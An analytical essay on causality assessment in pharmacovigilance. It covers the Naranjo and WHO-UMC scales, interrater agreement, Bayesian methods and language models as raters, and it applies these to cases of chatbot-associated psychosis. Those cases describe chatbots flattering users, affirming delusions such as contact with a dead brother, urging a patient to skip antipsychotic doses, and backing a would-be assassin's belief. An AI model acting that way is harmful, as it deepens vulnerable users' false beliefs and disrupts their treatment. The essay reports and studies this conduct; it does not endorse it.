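"Probable" can mean different things under the two methods. A case with a strong rival explanation can reach "probable" on the Naranjo scale if it scores enough points on other questions, for instance from a positive rechallenge, whereas the WHO-UMC criteria require the rival explanation to be unlikely. A "probable" rating is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the method. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's reporting software, VigiFlow, has separate entries for WHO-UMC, Naranjo, a French method and a vaccine method (*Documenting causality assessments*). It also accepts several assessments of one report, so a national drug-safety centre can record its disagreement with the sender.

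The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* (2024) notes that identifying a safety signal typically takes more than one case, so little usually depends on the verdict for any single case. To assess a series of cases, the Centre uses criteria that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965.

### How far raters agree

Agreement between raters means little until one allows for luck. Two raters who each call 90 percent of cases "possible", entirely at random, will agree on 82 percent of them. Kappa corrects for this:

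κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The two random raters have a kappa of 0.

Naranjo and colleagues drew 63 cases at random from 335 published in five leading medical journals in 1978. Two physicians and four pharmacists first sorted them independently by the conventional definitions of "definite", "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". Pairs of raters agreed on 38 to 63 percent of cases, with kappas of 0.21 to 0.40, according to the abstract; the paper's table gives slightly narrower ranges. Six weeks later they scored the same cases, reshuffled, using the scale's ten questions. Agreement rose to between 83 and 92 percent, and kappa to between 0.69 and 0.86. A third round about four months later gave similar results.

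The gain is large, and the raters were also far more consistent with their own earlier verdicts when they used the scale both times. But these were published cases, which tend to be better documented than the reports regulators receive. Naranjo and colleagues also had three hospital physicians score 28 new cases. The physicians' scores correlated well (0.76 to 0.87), but the paper gives no kappa for that group.

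Other users have agreed less closely. Gallagher and colleagues, seven investigators in Liverpool studying drug reactions in children, each scored 40 hospital cases on the Naranjo scale and reached an overall kappa of only 0.45. They also objected that the scale underrated some reactions. Some children had repeated bouts of fever and low white-cell counts during chemotherapy, which every investigator thought were definite reactions, but these cases scored below the 9 points the scale requires for "definite".

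The Liverpool tool replaces the Naranjo scale's points with a flowchart of mostly yes-or-no questions. With the first version, 85 percent of verdicts were "definite". The second produced kappas of 0.27 on ten children's cases and 0.13 on ten adults' cases. With the third and final version, the seven investigators reached 0.48 on the original 40 cases and 0.60 on 40 new ones, where the Naranjo scale reached 0.44. On 37 case reports drawn at random from a pharmacy journal, the global kappa was 0.43, and most pairs of raters disagreed by more than one category on some reports, for example "possible" against "definite".

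The Liverpool tool then produced lower agreement among raters who had not developed it. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, took 48 drug-event pairs, each one drug and one suspected reaction, from a survey of four South African hospitals. For each pair, two of four experienced raters, chosen at random, used the Liverpool tool and the other two used the WHO-UMC categories, so nobody judged the same case twice. Kappa was 0.61 for WHO-UMC and 0.27 for the Liverpool tool. The raters agreed exactly on 34 of the 48 pairs with WHO-UMC and on 22 with the Liverpool tool.

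Surprisingly, a loosely worded method did better than a flowchart, but the study is too small to settle the matter. The confidence intervals overlap slightly (0.43 to 0.80 against 0.07 to 0.46), and any two raters shared at most ten cases per method. The raters were also used to global introspection and new to the flowchart. They did not know how to proceed with the flowchart if the patient had died, if nobody had stopped the drug, or if a second drug was also suspected. All four felt that it led them towards "probable" in cases they thought definite.

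Each tool produced clearly higher agreement when its own developers used it than when others did. Some of that agreement presumably comes from shared habits that the instructions leave out. Structured questions help raters agree on dates and test results, but much less on alternative causes. Naranjo and colleagues traced most disagreement to question 5, on alternative causes, which the pharmacists more often answered with "don't know". In the South African study, one of the two significant differences was on a Liverpool question on the same subject, where clinicians were much readier than pharmacists to rate another cause as unlikely.

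### What the scales cannot express

Nobody has shown that a Naranjo total measures probability. Gallagher and colleagues note that the original paper does not justify the weights or the cut-offs, and that nobody has justified them since. A total of 6 does not make causation twice as likely as a total of 3 does, and "probable" does not mean more than 50 percent. Somebody who has decided to assert a finding if its probability is above 20 percent can't tell from the total whether it is.

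Fixed points also don't reflect how strong each clue is. Question 1 adds one point whether the drug causes the reaction in one patient in ten or one in a million, and the first person to have a new reaction can't get that point because there are no earlier reports of it. None of the ten questions covers how common the event is without the drug.

Missing information also limits Naranjo scores. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) had human assessors score 1,562 drug-event pairs from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of reported reactions. Every pair scored zero on five of the ten questions (4 and 6 to 9), so the most any pair could earn was 7, too low for "definite". The assessors rated 867 pairs doubtful, 685 possible and 10 probable.

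The Naranjo scale's "possible" category includes both weak cases and poorly documented ones. A patient who fell ill after taking a drug, but whose own disease could easily explain the illness, scores 2 − 1 = 1, which is enough for "possible". A patient who had a real and serious reaction falls into the same category if the doctor recorded little more than the date and the diagnosis. The WHO-UMC system does have a separate category, "unassessable", for cases with too little information, and the South African raters used it for 13 of their 96 WHO-UMC verdicts.

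Naranjo and colleagues also tell raters to score each suspect drug separately and treat the one with the highest total as the most likely cause. Suppose a patient starts two antibiotics on the same day, develops a rash that a doctor confirms, and stops both together, after which the rash clears. Both drugs are known to cause rashes. Each earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 points and loses one because the other antibiotic is an alternative cause. Both score 4 points, which is rated "possible", even if it is almost certain that one of them caused the rash.

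The hardest objection is that raters can agree and all be wrong, as Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge. No standard exists that could show which reactions a drug really caused, so they compared their raters with a consensus of three experts, all co-authors of the paper, and found kappas of 0.64 to 0.71. They also checked that events with a definite non-drug cause received negative scores, which is more reassuring, though nobody needs a scale for clear-cut cases.

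### Odds in place of points

Lane and colleagues, among them Naranjo himself, proposed in 1986 to calculate the probability directly with Bayes' theorem. The calculation starts with the *prior odds*, which are the odds that the drug caused such an event in a typical patient who took it:

prior odds = (*risk with the drug* − *risk without it*) / *risk without it*

Each piece of evidence from the case then has a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that finding if the drug caused the event divided by its probability if something else did. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratios for history, timing, characteristics of the event, dechallenge and rechallenge gives the final odds. Odds of *o* to 1 correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*).

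For the boy with diarrhoea, Lane and colleagues cite a hospital study in which about 10 percent of children (130 of 1,320) had diarrhoea within two days of starting amoxicillin. The other figures in this table are guesses for illustration.

| Evidence | If amoxicillin caused it | If something else did | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: 10% of such children get diarrhoea with the drug, 4% without | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
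| History: he goes to day care | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Timing: it began within a day of the first dose | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Characteristics: watery stools | Equally likely | Equally likely | 1 |
| Dechallenge: it ended within two days of the last dose | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Rechallenge: not tried | – | – | 1 |

The product is 6, so the odds are 6 to 1 that amoxicillin caused the diarrhoea, a probability of about 86 percent. The same boy scored 3 points on the Naranjo scale, partly because the dechallenge, which counts heavily in this calculation, earned him only one point on that scale.

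The result is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. If 8 percent of such children get diarrhoea without the drug instead of 4, the prior odds fall from 1.5 to 0.25 and the final probability falls to 50 percent. A rechallenge could change the result even more. Suppose the boy takes amoxicillin again in the spring and the diarrhoea returns, which is 70 percent likely if the drug caused the first bout and 10 percent likely if it didn't. The ratio of 7 raises the odds from 6 to 42, a probability of about 98 percent.

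Lane and colleagues' method also handles the two antibiotics better. It first calculates the odds that each drug, rather than a non-drug cause, was responsible, as if no other drug were suspected. It then divides each drug's odds by one plus the sum of the other drugs' odds. If each antibiotic has odds of 10 to 1 when considered alone, its adjusted odds are 10/11, a probability of 48 percent, and the probability that one or the other caused the rash is 95 percent. This works only if exactly one of the listed causes is the true one. Two drugs that act together need their own entry on the list. Two drugs that would each have been enough alone raise the same problem as the two fires in *Kingston*, because the method defines a cause by the but-for test.

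Many reviewers object that they have no figures for most of the table. Lane and colleagues reply that a probability is the price at which someone would either buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. On that view, an assessor always has a probability, however vague. An assessor unsure whether it is one third or one half can run the calculation with both and do more work only if the answer changes. Assessors who use a points scale make the same guesses without realizing it.

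Their better argument is that the parts can be tested even though the verdict can't. I think this is decisive for anyone troubled by the lack of a true standard.

Researchers cannot confirm that amoxicillin caused this boy's diarrhoea, but they can count how many children get diarrhoea with and without the drug and measure how soon it starts.

The method has never become routine. Lane and colleagues concede that it fails their own criterion of repeatability, mainly because it has no standard way to determine which probabilities an assessor needs to evaluate. They thought such standards were possible for particular drugs or drug-induced diseases. According to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*, the drug-safety centre in Porto has used a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, since 2018. Experts defined the network to stand in for their own global introspection when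 they are short of time, so it relies on their judgement instead of checking it.

### Language models as raters

The American database received more than two million reports in 2025, far more than experts can assess one by one, and several groups have tried using language models for the work. Lopez and colleagues built a system of four agents that run on language models. One searches the medical literature, one checks whether the drug's label lists the reaction, one decides whether the event is an objective sign or only a symptom, and one assesses the case as a whole. A human then turns the agents' notes into Naranjo scores.

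The final category matched the expert reference in 79.4 percent of the 1,562 pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. These figures somewhat overstate the system's performance. On five questions every pair scored zero, so agreement was perfect by default, and a single report supplied 371 of the pairs. A junior assessor also drafted the reference scores, and apparently the same person scored the agents' notes. Question 5 was again the weakest, with 85.4 percent agreement but a kappa of only 0.269, because chance alone would have produced about 80 percent agreement. The system was much more inclined than the experts to find an alternative cause, scoring lower than they did in 205 pairs and higher in 23.

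*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the WHO-UMC categories without a human in the loop. Three experts classified each of 337 drug-event pairs from 55 cases in the same database. In a first trial, the experts' agreement fell short of the modest target, a kappa of 0.50. Only after they discussed how to read the criteria did it reach 0.641 in a second trial and 0.762 on the real cases.

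Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, did best, with a kappa of 0.641 against the experts' majority verdict. In one set-up it matched the experts on 80 percent of pairs, though a program that always answered "unlikely" would have matched them on 61 percent. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what current ones can do. But the cases were easier than usual, because Ha and colleagues chose only reports with complete dates for every drug.

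The model performed well at both ends of the scale but poorly in the middle. It matched the experts on about 90 percent of the pairs they had called "unlikely" or "certain", but on only 28 percent of those they had called "possible", most of which it placed in a neighbouring category. Ha and colleagues suggest using models for initial sorting and sending the pairs they label "possible" to an expert. With this model, about 72 percent of the pairs that the experts had called "possible" would not have been sent to an expert, because the model had labelled them differently.

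## Scoring a chatbot as if it were a suspected drug

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence. Some medicines can cause it, and doctors score those cases on the Naranjo scale as they would any other suspected drug reaction. Psychiatrists have recently begun publishing cases of patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. People start, stop and resume using chatbots much as they do medicines, so a rater can at least try the scale's ten questions on these cases.

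### Ms. A

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional called Ms. A. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder, for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic, and she understood how language models work. After being on call left her 36 hours short of sleep, she began using GPT-4o, then the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Some of her questions were mundane, but others were about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wanted to know if he had made an AI copy of himself that she was "supposed to find".

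She spent another sleepless night on this, giving the chatbot details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As her conviction grew, it assured her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".

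Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and sure that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. The delusions cleared on the last, cariprazine, with a sedative at night as needed. She went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, which now used a newer model, GPT-5. She named it Alfred and had long conversations with it, partly as therapy. Three months after the first episode, when she had again lost sleep because of air travel, the belief about her brother returned, along with a new one that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital, went back on cariprazine and recovered.

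### Two scores for the first episode

Suppose two raters score the first episode. The strict one gives points only for what the case establishes, and the generous one takes the sequence of events at face value.

| Question | Strict | Generous | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conclusive earlier reports | 0 | 0 | There were none |
| 2. Event after exposure | +2 | +2 | The delusion took hold during the chats |
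| 3. Improvement on stopping | 0 | +1 | Treatment began as use stopped |
| 4. Return on re-exposure | 0 | +2 | Sleep loss and the stimulant returned too |
| 5. Other possible causes | −1 | −1 | Sleep loss, stimulant, mood disorder |
| 6. Return on placebo | 0 | 0 | Not tried |
| 7. Toxic level in the blood | 0 | 0 | No equivalent |
| 8. Worse at a higher dose | 0 | 0 | No comparison on record |
| 9. Similar earlier reaction | 0 | 0 | She had never used a chatbot |
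| 10. Objective evidence | +1 | +1 | Hospital staff observed the psychosis |
| **Total** | **2 (possible)** | **5 (probable)** | |

Question 1 would probably still score zero today, since Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) conclude in their literature review, *Characterizing the spiral*, that no reported case has established a causal relationship between AI use and delusions. The raters' three-point difference comes entirely from dechallenge and rechallenge, and the generous rater has a precedent for scoring this way. In *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia*, Hariri (2026) scored the case of a soldier who became psychotic about three and a half months into treatment that included the antibiotic cycloserine. His symptom rating fell from 52 at his first psychiatric visit to 25 two days after his doctors stopped the cycloserine,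 but by then he had been on rising doses of an antipsychotic for more than three weeks. Hariri gave the dechallenge point anyway and reached a total of 4. The total would have been 7 if the soldier had not been taking other drugs.

A total of 2 provides very little information. *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines* reports nine patients with eye inflammation after vaccination. All nine scored 2, from the same three answers that the strict rater gives for Ms. A. Both raters would classify Ms. A's case as "possible" under the WHO-UMC categories, because "probable" requires other explanations to be unlikely.

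Raters should score the other suspects too. The generous rater would give methylphenidate the same points as the chatbot, plus one on question 1 because psychosis on stimulants is well documented. That makes 6 for the drug against 5 for the chatbot. The strict rater would get 3 against 2. Under Naranjo's highest-total rule, the stimulant ranks above the chatbot both times, but only because doctors have been writing about stimulants for decades. Sleep loss would also score 6 or 3. All three suspects were present before the first episode, absent or much reduced in hospital, and present again before the second, so scoring the sequence cannot separate them. The scale also cannot represent the possibility that Ms. A fell ill because the three acted together, since it ignores interactions, as *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*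 notes.

For comparison, *Corticosteroid-induced severe psychiatric manifestations in a patient with leptomeningeal metastases* describes a cancer patient whose psychosis appeared within 24 to 36 hours of each exposure to steroids, improved when the steroids were stopped, and came back worse when they were resumed. There was no reasonable alternative cause, and the case scored 10, which is "definite".

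### Which questions carry over

Timing applies well to chatbots because a chat log records the minute of every message, while a drug reviewer often has only the patient's memory of when the tablets started. Question 10 also applies, although it covers only whether the psychosis happened. Delusions can recede and return, so dechallenge and rechallenge are possible in principle. Planning a rechallenge that risks another psychosis would be unethical, but a hospital stay followed by discharge often provides both without anyone planning it.

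The question about other causes also carries over, and it is the weakest part of the scoring, as it is for drugs. Ms. A had lost sleep on call before she opened the chatbot, so that loss is a confounder. She lost the next night's sleep because she was using the chatbot. If that second night pushed her into psychosis, sleep loss was part of how the chatbot caused the harm, yet a rater would deduct a point for it under question 5. The stimulant still justifies the deduction in her case. In another patient, a rater might lower the chatbot's score because of an effect through which it caused the harm.

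Nothing in a chat log corresponds to the level of a drug in the blood. A blood level shows how much of the drug reached the body, but a log shows only what appeared on the screen. The nearest substitute is to check whether the replies endorsed the belief, and whether they did so before or after the user was sure of it. In Ms. A's log, she raised the idea about her brother herself, and the chatbot encouraged it later, mixing the encouragement with warnings.

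To answer the placebo question, someone would have to decide what counts as an inactive chatbot. It could be a model that talks just as long without flattering the user, or a video game that keeps her up all night, and each would test a different suspicion. The result of a but-for test depends on the same choice of comparison.

Dose could be measured in hours of use or number of messages. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), Harvard psychiatrist John Torous lists conversations of thousands of messages as a risk factor. But users set their own dose, and people who are falling ill may talk to the chatbot more.

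A chatbot case can score at most 7 if questions 6 and 7 are left out, there are no conclusive earlier reports, and there is another possible cause, as there nearly always is in psychosis. That is too low for the category "definite", regardless of what happened.

### Illness, upgrades and treatment

In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, gives three possible explanations for the link between heavy chatbot use and psychosis. The heavy use may be a symptom, like the many showers a patient of Sarma's takes when becoming manic, which don't cause the mania. The chatbot may also bring on psychosis in someone who was never predisposed to it, or make a predisposed person ill sooner or more severely.

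The Naranjo scale handles the first reading poorly. Question 2 covers only whether the event came after the exposure, but someone may turn to a chatbot because of an illness that nobody has recognised yet. Ms. A's early wish to find something she was "supposed to find" may already have been part of her illness, or it may have been ordinary grief in a tired person. A strict rater who believed the psychosis came first would answer "no" to question 2, lowering the total from 2 to −1, which is rated "doubtful".

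A chatbot can contribute to harm even when the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whom doctors had already diagnosed with psychosis and put on the antipsychotic paliperidone. He was soon spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. If the event is the psychosis, the answer to question 2 is "no", which subtracts a point. If the event is the failure of the treatment, the answer is "yes", which adds two. A rater therefore has to name the harm before scoring it, and for a chatbot the harm will often be a worsening or a delay.

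The change of model between Ms. A's two episodes also makes it unclear whether the second counts as a rechallenge. When a patient takes the same antibiotic again, the reviewer knows that it is the same substance. Ms. A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate" than GPT-4o, and her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. If the suspected ingredient is the older model's readiness to agree, GPT-5 was closer to a placebo than to a second dose. The generous rater would then have to remove the two points for rechallenge and subtract one under question 6, lowering the total from 5 to 2. If the suspected ingredient is immersion, meaning long hours with something she treated as a companion, GPT-5 supplied it too and the two points can stay. The first episode may also have left her more vulnerable, so that a weaker exposure was enough.

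Treatment is the most common confounder, because most patients who stop using a chatbot have just entered hospital. An antipsychotic would be expected to relieve psychosis whatever its cause, unlike an antidote to the chatbot, so recovery on it doesn't help identify the cause.

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, had the same difficulty with a man in his thirties who had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event and then slept about five hours in six nights. GPT-4o told him that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". In hospital he received an antipsychotic, sleeping tablets and a care plan that included the words "no ChatGPT", and he improved over two weeks. He later stopped taking the antipsychotic and kept improving, which makes it less likely that the antipsychotic alone explains his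 recovery, but he was also avoiding psychedelics. Shah and Morrin think the drugs he took at the event were the more likely cause, and they call the extent of any contribution by the chatbot speculative.

Doctors can reduce this confusion by changing one thing at a time when it is safe. The Saudi soldier's antipsychotic had several weeks to work before his doctors stopped the cycloserine, and he had reported only a 15 to 20 percent improvement. But his last dose increase came a week before the big improvement, so part of that improvement may have been a delayed effect of the antipsychotic.

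### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author, object

Torous, the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and the patient adviser Spencer Roux have proposed replacing the question "is this AI psychosis?" with one about the chatbot's role. They distinguish four:

- A *catalyst* triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness.
- An *amplifier* makes existing symptoms worse.
- A *co-author* develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges and encourages risky action. Torous's example is the young man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had supported his belief that he was an assassin.
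- An *object* is what the delusion is about, as when a person believes that the chatbot has supernatural powers.

An amplifier strengthens a chain of events and a catalyst starts one, but a chatbot in the object role may not contribute at all. Torous describes a person who is developing schizophrenia, is unusually suspicious in general and starts to believe a chatbot has supernatural powers. Without the chatbot, the illness would probably develop anyway, with some other object.

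The roles also overlap, because they describe different things. Catalyst and amplifier depend on the patient's state beforehand, co-author on how the conversation went, and object on the content of the delusion. Ms. A's log fits the co-author role, and by her second episode ChatGPT was also an object. Whether it was a catalyst depends on the definition. Her case meets Torous's definition because she had no history of psychotic illness, but other researchers reserve the word for "previously healthy" people, and she was under treatment for three psychiatric conditions.

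The word "catalyst" also implies a but-for claim, since Torous applies it to people who were not otherwise likely to fall ill. He calls this role very hard to prove and believes it is very rare.

### The Vanderbilt records

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) applied the four roles to hospital records. They started with 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 for words connected with AI, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters read the remaining notes and discarded chance matches, leaving 73 patients. Seventeen had used AI for something neutral, such as finding recipes. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use. The raters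 judged that chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in the other 28, whose cases the researchers call AI psychosis.

The researchers assigned 18 of those 28 cases to the amplifier role, six to object, three to catalyst and none to co-author. One case fitted no role. The raters agreed on 86.1 percent of decisions about a patient's group and 83.3 percent of decisions about roles, and a third researcher settled the rest.

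Those percentages include agreement by chance. If the two raters used the roles about as often as they appear in the final tally, they would have agreed on about 47 percent of cases by chance, which puts kappa for the roles at roughly 0.68. That is better than most outside users of the drug scales have achieved. But kappa measures how consistently two people read the same notes, and Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that the rating system is not clinically validated. They also had no chat logs, which may be why they found no co-authors, since a story that grows over hundreds of messages is visible in the conversation but hardly appears in a doctor's summary.

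The count of 18 amplifiers is less informative than it looks, because the raters included a patient in the group of 28 only if they thought chatbot use had worsened the psychosis, which is what an amplifier does. It is more interesting that 17 of the 28 patients (61 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 percent of the neutral users. Only three of the 28 were catalysts and one fitted no role, so the raters must have classed at least 13 first-episode patients as amplifier or object cases. For many of them, the choice presumably depended on whether symptoms had started before the heavy use did, and notes written after a patient arrives in crisis are poor evidence of that.

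Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. Other possible explanations are that people who don't yet know they are ill take their new ideas to a chatbot, or that doctors ask more about daily life at a first visit.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues connect this with the model's documented tendency to flatter its users, but say that their study design cannot establish causation. Chatbot use was also growing over the same years, and doctors were probably becoming more willing to record it.

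### Arguments for and against a causal reading

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he says he is "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but adds that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it. He reasons that optimising chatbots on user feedback has made them inclined to agree with and praise users, while a person forming a delusion needs someone to lead them back to reality. His group has since screened the records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients and found several in whom chatbot use seemed to have done harm, mostly by worsening delusions, according to Aarhus University's *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness*.

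Pierre and colleagues also use Ms. A's log to argue that ChatGPT "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. They reason that patients have long had delusions about radio and television, but ChatGPT, unlike a television, answered her.

Torous, by contrast, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but none came to his clinic. He suspects that press reports leave out family history and other medical context. The press reports do rest on thin evidence. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases, most of them suicides. Of the 61 articles whose main evidence could be identified, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and one on medical or police documents. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* treats the phenomenon as a familiar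 illness in a contemporary form, though it grants that an interactive system can more easily reinforce a delusion.

Much of this disagreement is about the catalyst role. Torous doubts that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic, and Østergaard's evidence is mainly about people who were already prone to illness, so both can be right. Pierre and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that merely reinforces existing delusions might be "more coincidental than causal". This goes further than the sceptics need to, because reinforcement is a causal role. If the conversations brought on Ms. A's illness a month early, or made an odd idea about her brother serious enough to put her in hospital for a week, they contributed to the harm even if she would eventually have become psychotic without them.

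The evidence is also better for smaller claims. Shah and Morrin's patient refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason, and the transcript contains that advice. His case doesn't show what made him manic, but it gives fairly good grounds for thinking the chatbot helped delay his treatment.

### Recording the event without claiming a cause

*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a category for clinicians who have to record a case now but may not want to take a side. A digital adverse event is an unintended negative outcome, whether cognitive, emotional, behavioural, relational or psychiatric, that is "temporally associated" with the use of a digital system, particularly conversational AI. The category covers emotional dependence and social withdrawal as well as psychosis. Clinicians would describe each event on five axes: the kind of symptom, the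 presumed mechanism, the severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. The paper calls this monitoring "digital psychopathovigilance", after the pharmacovigilance that drug regulators practise.

The field has few alternatives to this approach. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found that none of the studies it reviewed defined what counted as an adverse event, and only two reported formal monitoring.

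A definition based only on timing makes reports easy to file, as with car crashes that happen while the automation is on, but it also includes many coincidences. ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of weekly users, so many people who become psychotic in a given month will have used a chatbot the week before, whether or not it affected them. The definition has no time window to exclude some of these cases. The axis for presumed mechanism also brings in the causal opinion that the definition leaves out, so reports would be easier to compare if clinicians recorded that opinion separately from the facts.

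Ms. A's case suggests that a later rater would need the name and version of the model, the date of the first odd belief, the date heavy use began, the hours of sleep in the days before, and the dates on which the patient stopped or restarted each drug and the chatbot. Most of these are easy to collect during an admission but nearly impossible to reconstruct a year later. Sarma, Pierre and colleagues in San Francisco and at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, which would bring several of those dates together.

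## From group risk to a single case

Ms. A's doctors could list the possible causes of her illness, but they could not tell how much more often people like her fall ill when they use a chatbot. Finding that out requires counting the harm in two groups, one exposed to the chatbot and one not. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, summarise the comparison as the relative risk (RR), which is the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the unexposed group. An RR of 1 means that the risk is the same in both groups. The RR bears mainly on general causation, but some courts also use it to decide specific causation.

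### The doubling rule

Suppose that 20 of every 100,000 people who don't use a chatbot have a psychotic episode in a given year, and that 30 of every 100,000 similar people who do use one have an episode. The RR is 1.5. About 20 of the 30 users would have fallen ill anyway, so the chatbot accounts for the other 10, a third of the cases. With *R*₁ for the risk in the exposed group and *R*₀ for the risk in the unexposed group, the share of exposed cases due to the exposure is

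(*R*₁ − *R*₀) / *R*₁ = 1 − *R*₀/*R*₁ = 1 − 1/RR

If the relative risk (RR) is 3, there are 60 cases among the users, and the chatbot accounts for 40 of them, or two thirds. At an RR of 2, it accounts for exactly half. If nothing distinguishes a patient from the other exposed cases, this share is also the probability that the exposure caused that patient's illness. A court deciding whether causation is more likely than not can therefore check whether the RR is above 2.

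American courts have done so at least since the Ninth Circuit's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995), an appeal by families who blamed birth defects on the pregnancy drug Bendectin. According to Environmental Law Reporter (1995), they had to show that the drug more than doubled the likelihood of the defects. None of their epidemiologists claimed that it did, and the court excluded the experts' testimony. Schachtman Law, a lawyer's blog, quotes *Cooper*, a case about the diabetes drug Actos and bladder cancer. The studies in that case showed hazard ratios (a close relative of the RR) of 2.54 to 6.97, which correspond by the formula to probabilities of 61 and 86 percent.

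The formula assumes that the two groups are alike apart from the exposure and that the claimant is typical of the exposed group. It also leaves out everything known about the individual claimant. In Lane and colleagues' method, the prior odds are RR − 1, so an RR of 1.5 gives odds of 0.5 to 1, or a probability of 33 percent. If the claimant's chat log then shows a pattern four times as likely when the chatbot is the cause, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. A court that dismissed the claim because 1.5 is less than 2 would not have considered the log.

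### Harm that comes sooner or gets worse

The formula treats the chatbot as having contributed nothing to the 20 expected cases, but the chatbot may have made some of them happen earlier. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have happened later, and calls it a common fallacy to equate the excess share with the probability of causation.

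*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates this with four people. A and B are exposed, and each has an unexposed twin. A dies during the study, A's twin dies later but before the study ends, and B and B's twin survive. By the end, one of the two people in each group has died, so the RR is 1 and the formula gives a share of zero, even though the exposure hastened A's death.

The same thing can happen with the 30 chatbot users. If the chatbot brought forward 8 of the 20 expected episodes by a few months within the year, it contributed to 18 of the 30, or 60 percent, although the RR is still 1.5. Benefits can also hide harm. If the chatbot prevented 6 of the expected episodes and caused 16 others, there would still be 30 cases, but the chatbot would have caused 53 percent of them.

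For this reason the formula gives only a minimum. At most 20 of the 30 cases would have happened anyway, so at least 10 are due to the chatbot. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, concludes that an RR above 2 supports a finding of causation for a typical claimant, but an RR below 2 doesn't show that causation is unlikely.

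Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that epidemiologists can calculate the RR separately for successive periods after first exposure. That would pick up A's death if it fell in an earlier period than the twin's. The method works only if each period is shorter than the time by which the exposure advances the harm and contains enough cases to compare. A chatbot that brings a breakdown forward by three weeks would show up only in weekly counts. These counts miss worsening, because an episode counts once whether it lasts a week or a month. An investigator who suspects worsening has to count something else, such as days in hospital.

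This matters a good deal for chatbots, since most of the psychiatric evidence concerns people whose illness they may have hastened or aggravated.

### How many cases would follow chatbot use by chance

If 45 percent of a population used a chatbot last week and chatbots have no effect on suicide, about 45 percent of that week's suicides will be by people who used one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites about 850 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2025, some 18 percent of them in the United States. That is 153 million people, or about 45 percent of the US population. The United States has roughly 49,000 suicides a year, or 940 a week. Even if ChatGPT never influenced anyone, about 420 people a week, or 22,000 a year, would die by suicide within a week of using it. The true figure could be well above or below this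 because users and non-users differ in age and sex, but such deaths would still not be rare.

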